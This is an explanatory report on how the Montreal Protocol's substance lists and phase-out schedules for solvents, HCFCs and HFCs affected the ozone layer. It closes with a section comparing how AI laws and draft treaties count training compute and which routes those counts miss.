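| Five original CFCs | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, end by 2000 | 75% cut from 1994, end from 1996 |
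| Carbon tetrachloride | 85% cut from 1995, end from 2000 | 85% cut from 1995, end from 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | Freeze from 1993, 30% cut from 1995, 70% from 2000, end from 2005 | Freeze from 1993, 50% cut from 1994, end from 1996 |
| HCFCs | Reporting only | Cap from 1996, cuts from 2004, end from 2030 |

The methyl chloroform schedule was much stricter than the European Community had proposed. Days before the meeting, David Trippier, a British environment minister, told Parliament that the Community wanted a 25 per cent cut by 1994 and a 50 per cent cut by 2000, with further cuts to be considered in 1994 (Hansard, 1990). The parties set a phase-out date and promised to consider in 1992 whether they could move faster.

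The 1989 baseline favoured firms that had increased their output since Montreal. Methyl chloroform production in Western Europe, the United States and Japan was 18 per cent higher in 1989 than in 1986, the base year for the original CFCs. The freeze therefore let producers keep three years of growth, an advantage that ended when the limit reached zero.

HCFCs went into a separate Annex C as "transitional substances". The annex named 34 of them but gave no ODPs, so parties had no formula for adding them up. Parties had to report how much they produced, imported and exported, but could use as much as they liked.

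Governments instead put their expectations about HCFCs into a resolution that was not binding under the treaty. An earlier working group had begun drafting a code of conduct for substitutes but turned it into a declaration, according to UNEP's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting*. The final resolution asked users to control emissions, recycle HCFCs where possible and destroy them after their last use. It also called for regular reviews aimed at replacing HCFCs "no later than 2040 and, if possible, no later than 2020", according to UNEP.

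Developing countries could delay the new controls by ten years if their annual consumption of Annex B substances stayed below 0.2 ODP-weighted kilograms per person. A Multilateral Fund, financed by the richer parties, would pay their agreed extra costs of compliance. The amendment stated that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations would depend on this support. UNEP lists their eventual schedule for methyl chloroform as a freeze in 2003, cuts of 30 per cent in 2005 and 70 per cent in 2010, and a complete phase-out in 2015.

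### What Copenhagen changed

The Copenhagen meeting brought forward the phase-out of methyl chloroform by nine years and that of carbon tetrachloride by four. The parties could do this by adjustment because the London Amendment had already added both solvents to the list. An adjustment bound a state only for substances it had already agreed to control, so the new dates for the original CFCs applied to every party to the Protocol, but the new dates for the solvents applied only to states that had ratified the London Amendment.

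The Protocol set no limits on HCFCs that the parties could adjust, so they needed a second amendment. It also covered methyl bromide, a fumigant, and the hydrobromofluorocarbons (HBFCs), which companies could use in place of halons. The parties meant it to take effect on 1 January 1994, but too few states had ratified it by then, and it took effect on 14 June.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 September 1987 | Governments adopt the Protocol in Montreal |
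| October 1988 | A working group sets up the four expert panels |
| 1 January 1989 | The Protocol enters into force |
| August–November 1989 | Delegations discuss new controls in Nairobi and Geneva |
| 29 June 1990 | The parties adopt the London adjustments and amendment |
| 7 March 1991 | The London adjustments enter into force |
| 10 August 1992 | The London Amendment enters into force |
| 23–25 November 1992 | The parties meet in Copenhagen |
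| 1 January 1993 | The methyl chloroform freeze begins |
| 14 June 1994 | The Copenhagen Amendment enters into force |
| 1 January 1996 | Both solvents end in developed countries and the HCFC cap begins |

### How the HCFC cap worked

A freeze at the 1989 level of HCFC consumption would have left little room for firms to replace CFCs with HCFCs. The parties therefore gave each country an allowance linked to how much CFC it had used:

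HCFC cap = 3.1% of 1989 CFC consumption + 1989 HCFC consumption

Both quantities are in ODP tonnes. Suppose a country consumed 10,000 ODP tonnes of CFCs in 1989, along with 2,000 tonnes of HCFC-22. At an ODP of 0.055, the HCFC-22 comes to 110 ODP tonnes. The cap is therefore 310 + 110, or 420 ODP tonnes, which then falls as follows:

| From 1 January | Share of cap | Limit (ODP tonnes) | Equivalent in HCFC-22 (tonnes) |
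|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 100% | 420 | 7,640 |
| 2004 | 65% | 273 | 4,960 |
| 2010 | 35% | 147 | 2,670 |
| 2015 | 10% | 42 | 760 |
| 2020 | 0.5% | 2.1 | 40 |
| 2030 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 1996 this country could almost quadruple its use of HCFC-22. The same cap would allow 3,820 tonnes if it used only HCFC-141b, which has an ODP of 0.11, or 21,000 tonnes if it used only HCFC-123, which has an ODP of 0.02. The cap thus gave governments a reason to favour the less damaging HCFCs, which London's reporting rule had not done.

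The formula also gave higher caps to countries that still used a lot of CFCs in 1989. If the same country had already halved its CFC use by then, its cap would have been 265 ODP tonnes instead of 420. The cap applied only to consumption, so a producer could still make HCFCs for export beyond its own country's limit. The parties also put off trade controls on HCFCs, agreeing only to consider them by 1996, according to the Global Atmosphere Division.

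The CFC part of the cap was close to the HCFC use in UNEP's fourth scenario. In that scenario, HCFCs with an average ODP of 0.05 took half the CFC market, equal to 2.5 per cent of that market in ODP tonnes. Growth of 3 per cent a year from 1989 to 1996 would raise this to about 3.1 per cent of the 1989 level. The match may be a coincidence. HCFC use in the scenario kept growing until 2050, whereas the Copenhagen schedule ended it in 2030.

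### Whether the narrow first list was a mistake

The 1989 scenarios attribute about three-fifths of the possible reduction in chlorine to substances that the 1987 treaty left out. They are weaker evidence against the narrow list than they seem, because they show what would have happened if the parties had never added those substances. Limits on methyl chloroform actually began three and a half years after the first CFC freeze, those on carbon tetrachloride after five and a half years, and those on HCFCs after six and a half.

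Prather and Watson's model allows a rough estimate of how much such a delay would raise peak chlorine. In the model, ending all the gases five years later raised the peak by about 0.5 ppb. CFCs caused 87 per cent of that increase, so the solvents and HCFC-22 together added only about 0.07 ppb. This estimate assumes that the omitted substances would have ended at the same time as CFCs. If governments had ended methyl chloroform several years earlier, they could have lowered the peak by up to about 0.5 ppb, because the gas disappears quickly.

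The negotiators probably could not have agreed to anything so strict in 1987. They agreed only to halve CFCs and freeze halons, so methyl chloroform was unlikely to face more than a freeze. Freezing it at the 1986 level would have prevented about 108,000 tonnes of production in the three main regions in 1989. That is about 10,800 ODP tonnes, or less than 1 per cent of the CFCs consumed that year.

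Defenders of the narrow start can also point to later resistance. In 1989 some delegations in Nairobi still wanted more research before they would cut methyl chloroform, and in 1990 the European Community offered only to halve it by 2000. Governments would probably have resisted more in 1987, when they had less evidence and fewer substitutes. But listing the solvents might not have prevented an agreement, since the treaty included halons despite objections.

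The review clause made it easier to correct the list, but it guaranteed only an assessment. The parties acted quickly because the panels could link the ozone hole to chlorine and show that substitutes existed for most uses. If the evidence had been weaker or the substitutes further off, the review could have ended in a report without new limits. Even with strong evidence, the solvents had no binding limit under the treaty until more than five years after Montreal.

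The failure to require data on the solvents is the hardest part of the omission to defend. Canada had proposed separate schedules in 1987 for substances that governments were not ready to limit, and in London in 1990 the parties required reports on HCFCs without imposing cuts. A similar requirement for the solvents would have put little burden on producers and given the 1989 panels official figures on both chemicals. The solvents had been left out partly because reliable data were lacking.

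## What the wider list achieved and what it still leaves out

The limits agreed in London and Copenhagen soon had a measurable effect on the atmosphere. By 1999 the combined chlorine and bromine from ozone-depleting gases was falling by about 1 per cent a year. Most of the fall came from methyl chloroform, which the 1987 Protocol had left out. Carbon tetrachloride fell much more slowly, and HCFCs kept accumulating until 2021.

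### Projections under the 1987, 1990 and 1992 rules

Scientists track the threat to ozone with a quantity called equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC). It combines the chlorine and bromine available to destroy ozone in one part of the stratosphere in a given year:

EESC = Σ (concentration × chlorine atoms × share released) + 60 × Σ (concentration × bromine atoms × share released)

The concentrations come from air near the ground a few years earlier, because air takes that long to reach the stratosphere. The share released is the fraction of each gas that has broken up by the time the air gets there. Bromine counts about 60 times as much as chlorine because it destroys far more ozone per atom. For example, 3 parts per trillion (ppt) of a halon with one bromine atom per molecule counts as much as 180 ppt of chlorine, before allowing for the share released. A thousand ppt make one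 part per billion.

ODP measures the damage a kilogram of a substance will do over its whole time in the air. EESC measures how much ozone-destroying material is in the air now, whenever it was emitted. A treaty can therefore cut consumption in ODP tonnes almost to zero while EESC stays high for decades.

*Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?* compares how EESC would have changed under successive versions of the Protocol, assuming countries complied and never tightened the rules again.

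| Rules | Projected EESC |
|---|---|
| No Protocol, emissions grow by 3% a year | Nearly ten times the 1980 level by the mid-2050s |
| Montreal, 1987 | Grows, but much more slowly |
| London, 1990 | Grows more slowly still |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Falls in the long term |
| All changes up to 2007 | Returns to the 1980 level around mid-century |
| No emissions at all from 2020 | Returns to the 1980 level about a decade sooner |

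The London rules set end dates for CFCs and both solvents but did not produce a lasting fall, most likely because they put no limits on HCFCs or methyl bromide. A projection that treats those rules as final has to let emissions of both keep growing, and at 3 per cent a year emissions double roughly every 23 years. Copenhagen capped HCFCs but also brought forward the end dates for CFCs and the solvents, so comparing the two agreements cannot show how much of the improvement came from the cap alone.

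Even a complete halt to emissions could now achieve little, as the last row shows. The 2014 edition of the same explainer estimated that ending all emissions in 2014 would bring recovery forward by about 13 years, compared with about ten for a halt in 2020. Most of the remaining delay comes from gas already in the air.

### Why methyl chloroform fell so fast

*Halocarbons and Other Atmospheric Trace Species*, by Hall, Elkins and colleagues, reports measurements for 1998 and 1999 from a network of stations run by an American government laboratory. Methyl chloroform had fallen to less than half its 1992 peak and was still dropping by about 18 per cent a year, while CFC-11 was falling by only about 1 per cent a year and CFC-12 was still rising.

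The table converts each gas's yearly change into chlorine by multiplying it by the number of chlorine atoms in the gas's molecule. For the two solvents, it applies the rates of decline to the levels in one air sample from Samoa, which contained 47 ppt of methyl chloroform and 100 ppt of carbon tetrachloride.

| Gas | Change per year (ppt) | Chlorine atoms | Change in chlorine (ppt) |
|---|---|---|---|
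| Methyl chloroform | −8.5 | 3 | −25 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | −1.0 | 4 | −4 |
| HCFC-22 | +5.1 | 1 | +5 |
| HCFC-141b | +1.8 | 2 | +4 |
| HCFC-142b | +1.0 | 1 | +1 |

In mid-1999 the three HCFCs contributed about 170 ppt of chlorine, 6 per cent of the total from long-lived man-made gases. That total was therefore about 2,800 ppt, and the loss of 25 ppt from methyl chloroform was almost 1 per cent of it. This is close to the whole decline that Hall and colleagues measured, although their figure also includes bromine. Growth in HCFCs offset about two-fifths of the methyl chloroform decline in terms of chlorine, but less in terms of ozone, because HCFC-22 releases its chlorine slowly.

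Methyl chloroform fell quickly because of its short lifetime. If emissions stop, the share of a gas left after *t* years is e^(−t ÷ lifetime). The table uses assumed lifetimes of 5 years for methyl chloroform and 50 for CFC-11.

| Years after emissions stop | Methyl chloroform left | CFC-11 left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 90% |
| 10 | 14% | 82% |
| 20 | 2% | 67% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 55% |

Developed countries had to end production of methyl chloroform by January 1996. With a 5-year lifetime and no further emissions, half of the gas in the atmosphere at that point would have remained in mid-1999, which fits the measurements. But its concentration had peaked in 1992, a year before the treaty's freeze took effect. A gas's concentration starts to fall once emissions drop below the rate at which the atmosphere removes it, and American production had already fallen by about a quarter between 1990 and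 1992. The American tax and the expectation of a phase-out probably started the decline, and the legal limits then made it steeper.

The measurements also give an upper limit on the lifetime. If emissions had stopped completely, a decline of 18 per cent a year would mean a lifetime of about 5.5 years. Any remaining emissions would have offset part of the natural loss, so the true lifetime must be that or shorter. Hall and colleagues had another sign that emissions had collapsed. The northern hemisphere, where most methyl chloroform had been emitted, used to have noticeably more of it than the southern, but this difference had shrunk substantially.

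The decline in methyl chloroform also improved estimates of HCFC lifetimes, which scientists derived from that of methyl chloroform. It let them put an upper limit of 5.5 years on methyl chloroform's lifetime without knowing exactly how much industry was emitting, and from that they could set limits on the lifetimes of HCFCs.

This fast decline could happen only once. Hall and colleagues warned that once methyl chloroform was nearly gone, continued releases of halons could change the overall trend. Halon-1211 was still rising by 0.1 to 0.2 ppt a year, five years after developed countries had stopped making it. With bromine weighted at 60 times chlorine, that equalled 6 to 12 ppt of chlorine a year, about as much as the growth in HCFCs.

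Atmospheric carbon tetrachloride fell by only about 1 per cent a year. With a lifetime of between 30 and 50 years, it would have fallen by 2 to 3 per cent a year if emissions had stopped, so new emissions must have been replacing at least half of what the atmosphere removed. At the 100 ppt measured in Samoa, that implies roughly 26,000 to 60,000 tonnes of emissions a year. Even the lower end of this rough estimate is well above the 13,000 to 15,000 tonnes or so that UNEP's figures for 1995 left for all uses other than making CFCs. Leaks from chemical plants, old waste and unreported use could all have contributed. Listing carbon tetrachloride brought its direct use under the treaty's limits, but emissions from feedstock were still not counted.

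### HCFCs after Copenhagen

HCFCs kept building up in the atmosphere for almost three decades after Copenhagen. Hall and colleagues estimated that since 1998 the world had emitted more molecules of HCFCs than of CFCs, halons and both solvents combined. This shows how far industry had moved to HCFCs. They were still not the greatest threat to ozone, since each molecule does much less damage.

The Copenhagen cap applied only to developed countries. Article 5 parties initially had to freeze their HCFC consumption at its 2015 level from 2016 and end it in 2040. Since they also had to give up CFCs by 2010, they had good reason to move to HCFCs just as demand for refrigeration and air conditioning was growing. The late baseline gave them another reason to do so, because a country that increased its HCFC use by 2015 would have received a higher limit.

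In 2007 the parties changed the HCFC schedule by adjustment. They gave Article 5 parties an earlier baseline, the average of 2009 and 2010, and an earlier freeze, in 2013. They also required cuts of 10 per cent in 2015, 35 per cent in 2020 and 67.5 per cent in 2025. The new end dates, 2020 for developed countries and 2030 for Article 5 parties, were about a decade earlier than the previous ones. Small amounts for servicing existing equipment can continue for up to ten years after each date.

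The total amount of chlorine from HCFCs in the air kept rising for another 14 years. Western and colleagues (2024) found in *A decrease in radiative forcing and equivalent effective chlorine* that it peaked at about 322 ppt in 2021. That was almost double the 1999 level, although growth over those 22 years averaged about 7 ppt a year, compared with 10 ppt a year in the late 1990s. The decline that followed was the first since measurements began in the late 1970s, according to the University of Bristol's *The last ozone-layer damaging chemicals to be phased out are finally falling*. It came five years earlier than the 2022 assessment had projected.

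The total fell by less than 1 per cent between 2021 and 2023, according to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. At the 15.8-year lifetime that scientists used for HCFC-22 in 1991, the atmosphere would remove about 6 per cent of the gas each year, so emissions must still have been replacing more than nine-tenths of the loss. Leaks from existing equipment and foam, which production limits do not stop, help explain these emissions. HCFCs also warm the climate, and the trade publication Cooling Post reports that their warming effect is projected to return to its 1980 level only in 2082.

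HCFC production causes another problem, which the treaty's ODP count does not cover. Plants make HCFC-22 by reacting chloroform with hydrogen fluoride, and some of the chloroform reacts further to form HFC-23:

CHCl₃ + 2HF → CHClF₂ (HCFC-22) + 2HCl

CHCl₃ + 3HF → CHF₃ (HFC-23) + 3HCl

Chemical plants will keep making HCFC-22 after 2030 as feedstock for plastics such as PTFE, the coating on non-stick pans. The limits exempt this use. Making HCFC-22 also produces HFC-23, which contains no chlorine and does not deplete ozone but is one of the most powerful greenhouse gases the Protocol covers. Since January 2020, a 2016 amendment to the Protocol has required the countries that ratified it to destroy this by-product as far as practicable.

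Even so, measurements still show more HFC-23 in the air than governments' reported emissions can account for. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share emissions estimates based on air measurements, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the Protocol. They also discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how host countries would operate them.

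### The ozone layer in 2025 and 2026

At the Kigali meeting, the secretariat's head, Meg Seki, said that the Protocol had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, but their levels in the atmosphere have fallen much less. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 back to where they were before the ozone hole. The slow fall is no sign of large-scale cheating, because even with no further emissions, the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere would fall by only about 39 per cent in 25 years.

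The World Meteorological Organization expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 assessment. The next assessment has an executive summary, but the full report is not due until the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of the treaty's progress. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles (about 27 million square kilometres). The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that American government scientists attributed the difference partly to an unusually large polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates cold Antarctic air. Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research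 team, estimated that the same weather would have produced a hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had remained at their 2000 level. By that estimate, their decline since then made the 2026 hole perhaps 9 to 16 per cent smaller.

### What replaced the newly listed solvents

Once the parties listed methyl chloroform, many of its users switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no solvent. Others turned to trichloroethylene, which methyl chloroform had displaced in the 1970s, or to n-propyl bromide, which suppliers began to promote in the 1990s.

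Trichloroethylene does almost no damage to the ozone layer, but it causes cancer in humans, so Dow's 1979 warning about a return to more toxic solvents was partly right. But the risk depended on how governments regulated the alternatives. A user who returned to trichloroethylene in a sealed machine might expose workers to less solvent than one who kept using methyl chloroform in an open tank.

Production figures for trichloroethylene do not show how many users went back to it, because chemical companies also use it as feedstock for HFC-134a. Output could rise even while less of it was used for degreasing. Production figures for carbon tetrachloride posed the same difficulty in the 1980s.

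n-Propyl bromide is closer to a textbook regrettable substitution. It could clean metal parts in much the same machines as methyl chloroform, and adhesive makers used it too. But it contains bromine, and workers who breathed high concentrations suffered nerve damage. American toxicologists later concluded that it probably causes cancer as well.

The ozone damage from n-propyl bromide is hard to express as a single ODP. The solvent lasts only a few weeks in the air, so the amount of bromine that reaches the stratosphere depends on where it is released. Strong upward air currents in the tropics can carry some of the solvent to the stratosphere before it breaks down, but much less gets there from Europe or North America. An ODP that suits a factory in Germany would therefore be too low for one in Indonesia. In 2001 the parties asked governments to urge industry to limit the use of n-propyl bromide,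 but they have never added it to the list.

AFEAS collected data only on fluorocarbons, so its surveys cannot show how much use moved to either solvent. The evidence establishes that both served as replacements and that both harmed people, but not whether their total harm outweighed the benefit of giving up methyl chloroform.

### HFCs and the change in what the Protocol counts

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced both CFCs and HCFCs, mainly in cooling equipment and foam. They do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Whether switching to them helped the climate depends on what they replaced.

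Scientists compare greenhouse gases by global warming potential (GWP), the warming that a kilogram causes over 100 years relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The Protocol assigns a GWP of 10,900 to CFC-12 and 1,430 to HFC-134a. Replacing a kilogram of CFC-12 with a kilogram of HFC-134a therefore ended the ozone damage and cut the warming effect by 87 per cent.

The switch from HCFC-22 was less favourable. Many makers of air conditioners replaced it with R-410A, an equal mixture by weight of HFC-32 and HFC-125. These have GWPs of 675 and 3,500, so the mixture's GWP is about 2,090, compared with 1,810 for HCFC-22. The replacement ended the ozone damage but made each kilogram about 15 per cent worse for the climate. With Cooling Post's figure of 1,910 for HCFC-22, the increase is about 9 per cent. An R-410A machine that leaked less or used less electricity could still have had a smaller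 total effect on the climate.

HFCs were subject to some international limits before 2016. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, included them in a group of gases whose combined emissions developed countries had to limit. But those countries could meet their targets by cutting carbon dioxide or methane instead, and developing countries had no targets. Meanwhile, the Montreal Protocol's phase-outs were creating demand for HFCs in both developed and developing countries.

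In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to control HFCs through the Kigali Amendment. Every HFC has an ODP of zero, so the amendment measures HFCs by mass multiplied by GWP instead of in ODP tonnes. It requires countries to reduce consumption to a low level, but not to end it.

World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and almost all parties met their first reduction targets. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites the 2022 assessment's estimate that the Kigali Amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Richer countries continue to fund the transition through the Multilateral Fund. In November 2026 the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million was new money and the rest was left over from earlier contributions.

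### Dichloromethane, a growing source of chlorine

The Protocol still does not limit dichloromethane, a solvent with two chlorine atoms per molecule. Companies use it to strip paint, make medicines and blow foam, and as feedstock for HFC-32. It is one of the "very short-lived substances", which last less than six months in the air. Most of their chlorine never reaches the stratosphere, but the amount that does has risen substantially since the early 1990s.

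According to *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*, very short-lived gases supplied about 115 ppt of chlorine to the stratosphere by 2018, or 3.5 per cent of the total. That is small compared with the CFCs, but a 3 per cent increase in chlorine from these gases would cancel the recent fall in HCFC chlorine, which was at most about 3 ppt between 2021 and 2023.

The rise in dichloromethane does not show that firms adopted it to avoid the Protocol. Some may have used it in place of methyl chloroform or CFC-11, since it can clean metal and blow foam, but demand for medicines, paint strippers and HFC-32 would have raised production even without the treaty. Information on industrial sources is too poor to separate these causes, a problem negotiators also faced with the solvents in 1987.

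The EESC projections leave out very short-lived gases as well, because past measurements varied widely with time and place and future emissions are hard to predict. If dichloromethane emissions grow, ozone could recover later than those projections suggest. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports that in November 2026 a group of civil society organisations called for action on very short-lived substances and other threats such as nitrous oxide. Nitrous oxide also destroys ozone and remains outside the Protocol, but it comes largely from soils and fertiliser, and any use of it as a CFC substitute is too small to explain its rise.

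Waiting to list dichloromethane risks less lasting harm than waiting to list carbon tetrachloride did, because chlorine from dichloromethane would leave the stratosphere within a few years if emissions stopped. Until then, it would still deplete ozone while CFC levels are also high.

### How regrettable the three omissions were

The amount of CFC use a substitute replaced is a poor guide to how much harm its omission did. HCFCs replaced far more than the solvents did, but omitting them probably did the least harm. The table uses the lifetimes above to show how much of a tonne emitted in 1989 would still be in the air in 2026.

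| Substance emitted in 1989 | Share left in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Methyl chloroform | About 0.1% |
| HCFC-141b | 3% |
| HCFC-22 | 10% |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 29–48% |
| CFC-11 | 48% |

Methyl chloroform did the most avoidable damage in the short term. At the end of the 1980s it was destroying about as much ozone as CFC-11, and an early phase-out could have lowered peak chlorine by up to 0.5 parts per billion. Nearly all of the gas has since disappeared, so leaving it out of the original treaty has had little effect on when the ozone layer will recover, but the extra ultraviolet light that people received in those years cannot be undone. The term "regrettable substitution" describes the earlier move from trichloroethylene to methyl chloroform fairly well, because a smog rule encouraged the use of a solvent that harmed the stratosphere. But it fits the years after 1987 poorly, because most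 of the use in those years had begun before the treaty and the small excess may have had other causes.

Carbon tetrachloride was the least reversible omission. Much of what was emitted in the late 1980s is still in the air, and its slow decline in the 1990s shows that substantial emissions continued after the parties had listed it. But the omission itself did limited harm, because listing the substance in 1987 would not have stopped leaks from CFC plants or removed gas emitted in earlier decades. There is no good evidence that firms adopted it in place of CFC-113, so "regrettable substitution" was only a risk, which the London meeting averted.

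The negotiators intended HCFCs to be substitutes for CFCs. Replacing CFC-11 with HCFC-22 or HCFC-141b avoided about 90 per cent or more of the long-term ozone damage, and few people would regret that if the alternative was to keep using CFCs. How long HCFC use lasted is easier to criticise. If Article 5 parties had received earlier limits and enough money to meet them, some could have moved directly from CFCs to chemicals that harmed neither ozone nor the climate, at least in uses where such chemicals were already available. In many air conditioners, though, the likely alternative was an HFC, which would have spared the ozone layer sooner but with little benefit to the climate.

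## AI rules that count training compute and the routes they miss

Most proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence count training compute, much as the Montreal Protocol counts ODP tonnes. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, known as floating-point operations (FLOP), that chips perform to adjust those numbers during training. The largest training runs take more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

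Laws in Europe and the United States already use training compute to decide which companies must assess or report on the risks of their models. But developers can also make a model more capable in ways that add little or nothing to the count.

### Why drafters chose training compute

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, sets out the case for using training compute as the measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a regulator can verify it afterwards. Training an advanced model costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold keeps universities and small companies outside the rules.

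Training compute has also tracked capability. As developers add compute, data and parameters together, a model makes steadily fewer errors in predicting data it has not seen. Its ability to do particular tasks improves less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Compute therefore indicates a model's general capability fairly well, but it is a poor predictor of when a specific dangerous ability will appear, so the article recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

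The third attraction is that governments could follow the hardware from the factory to the data centre. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which a few companies supply. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

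The European Union's AI Act relies on training compute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate it. One method starts from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

The other starts from the model and suits most large language models:

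Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) takes about 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent, so a developer could in good faith report just under 10²⁵ when the true figure was up to about 1.3 × 10²⁵.

### What the treaty proposals count

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models above a training-compute threshold. The main thresholds ran from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Researchers also disagreed about which compute to count. Some would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Others would add post-training, meaning all later training, or even inference compute, which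 the finished model uses to perform tasks.

Scholefield and colleagues proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would let AI safety institutes set the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it. These institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, could also add other measures. Developers above the threshold would face audits of their models, security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, states would have to pause the model's development. The institutes could choose to count inference compute later, but states would have to sign before they knew what the treaty would count.

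Scher and colleagues, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a much more definite text. MIRI wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need none. Some models that already existed in 2025 exceeded the 10²⁴ limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

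The draft counts any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Post-training has a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, aimed mainly at models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. A treaty could not stop people from running those models, but it could try to stop them from making large modifications.

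These limits apply to a single run, and the definitions do not say whether to add up successive runs on the same model. A developer could propose ten rounds of post-training at 9 × 10²² FLOP each, totaling 9 × 10²³, without any round exceeding the limit. The inspectors could still refuse the proposal, because each round would be large enough to need their approval.

The draft does not count prompting toward training compute, because prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged. For the same reason, it probably does not count the compute a model uses to generate synthetic data, which is AI-produced text or other material for use in training. Inspectors would have some control over this route, because training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list.

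### What the European and American laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". It does not ban such models, but it requires their providers to assess and reduce that risk. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of parameters or the size of its data set. The Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose.

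The Act counts the compute that developers use to improve a model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells providers to include the compute used to generate synthetic data they discard. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100.

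This rule can make a large difference. Generating a token takes roughly a third as many operations as training a model of the same size on one. A company that keeps a tenth of what it generates therefore uses about 3.3 times as much compute to generate the data as to train on it. Leaving out the discarded samples would understate the combined total by about 70 per cent.

The guidelines exclude synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. The same data set could therefore add to a company's count only if the company kept it private. The guidelines also exclude safety tests, exploratory research and the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. In distillation, where a new model learns to imitate a parent model, they exclude the compute that trained the parent.

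Under a separate rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company could therefore use almost 10²⁵ FLOP to modify a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without taking on those duties.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, sets its training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden used the same figure in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary. The law addresses catastrophic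 risks, which include a model contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, Mondaq reported in April 2026. Legislators amended the text, so descriptions of the earlier bill may not match what the final Act counts. The table compares the other four texts.

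| Text | Threshold (FLOP) | Post-training | Synthetic data | Distillation | Inference for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI safety treaty (proposal) | Left to AI safety institutes | Left to institutes | Left to institutes | Left to institutes | Left to institutes |
| MIRI team's draft agreement (proposal) | Ban above 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training | Counted | Not named in the definition of training | Not named in the definition of training | Not counted |
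| EU AI Act with 2025 guidelines (law) | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ | Counted | Counted unless public | Parent's training not counted | Not counted |
| California's SB 53 (law) | Duties above 10²⁶ | Counted | Not named in Orrick's summary | Not named in Orrick's summary | Not named in Orrick's summary |

The EU counts some inference as training compute because it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. When a model generates text for a private training set, that compute counts towards the total for the model trained on the text, but it does not count if the same model generates the same text for a customer.

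### Whether any treaty caps training compute

No treaty in force appears to cap training compute, and in 2026 writers were still asking for one or designing one. In mid-2026, Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* urged governments to begin work on a prohibition. That November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments could constrain frontier AI development in ways outsiders could verify and audit.

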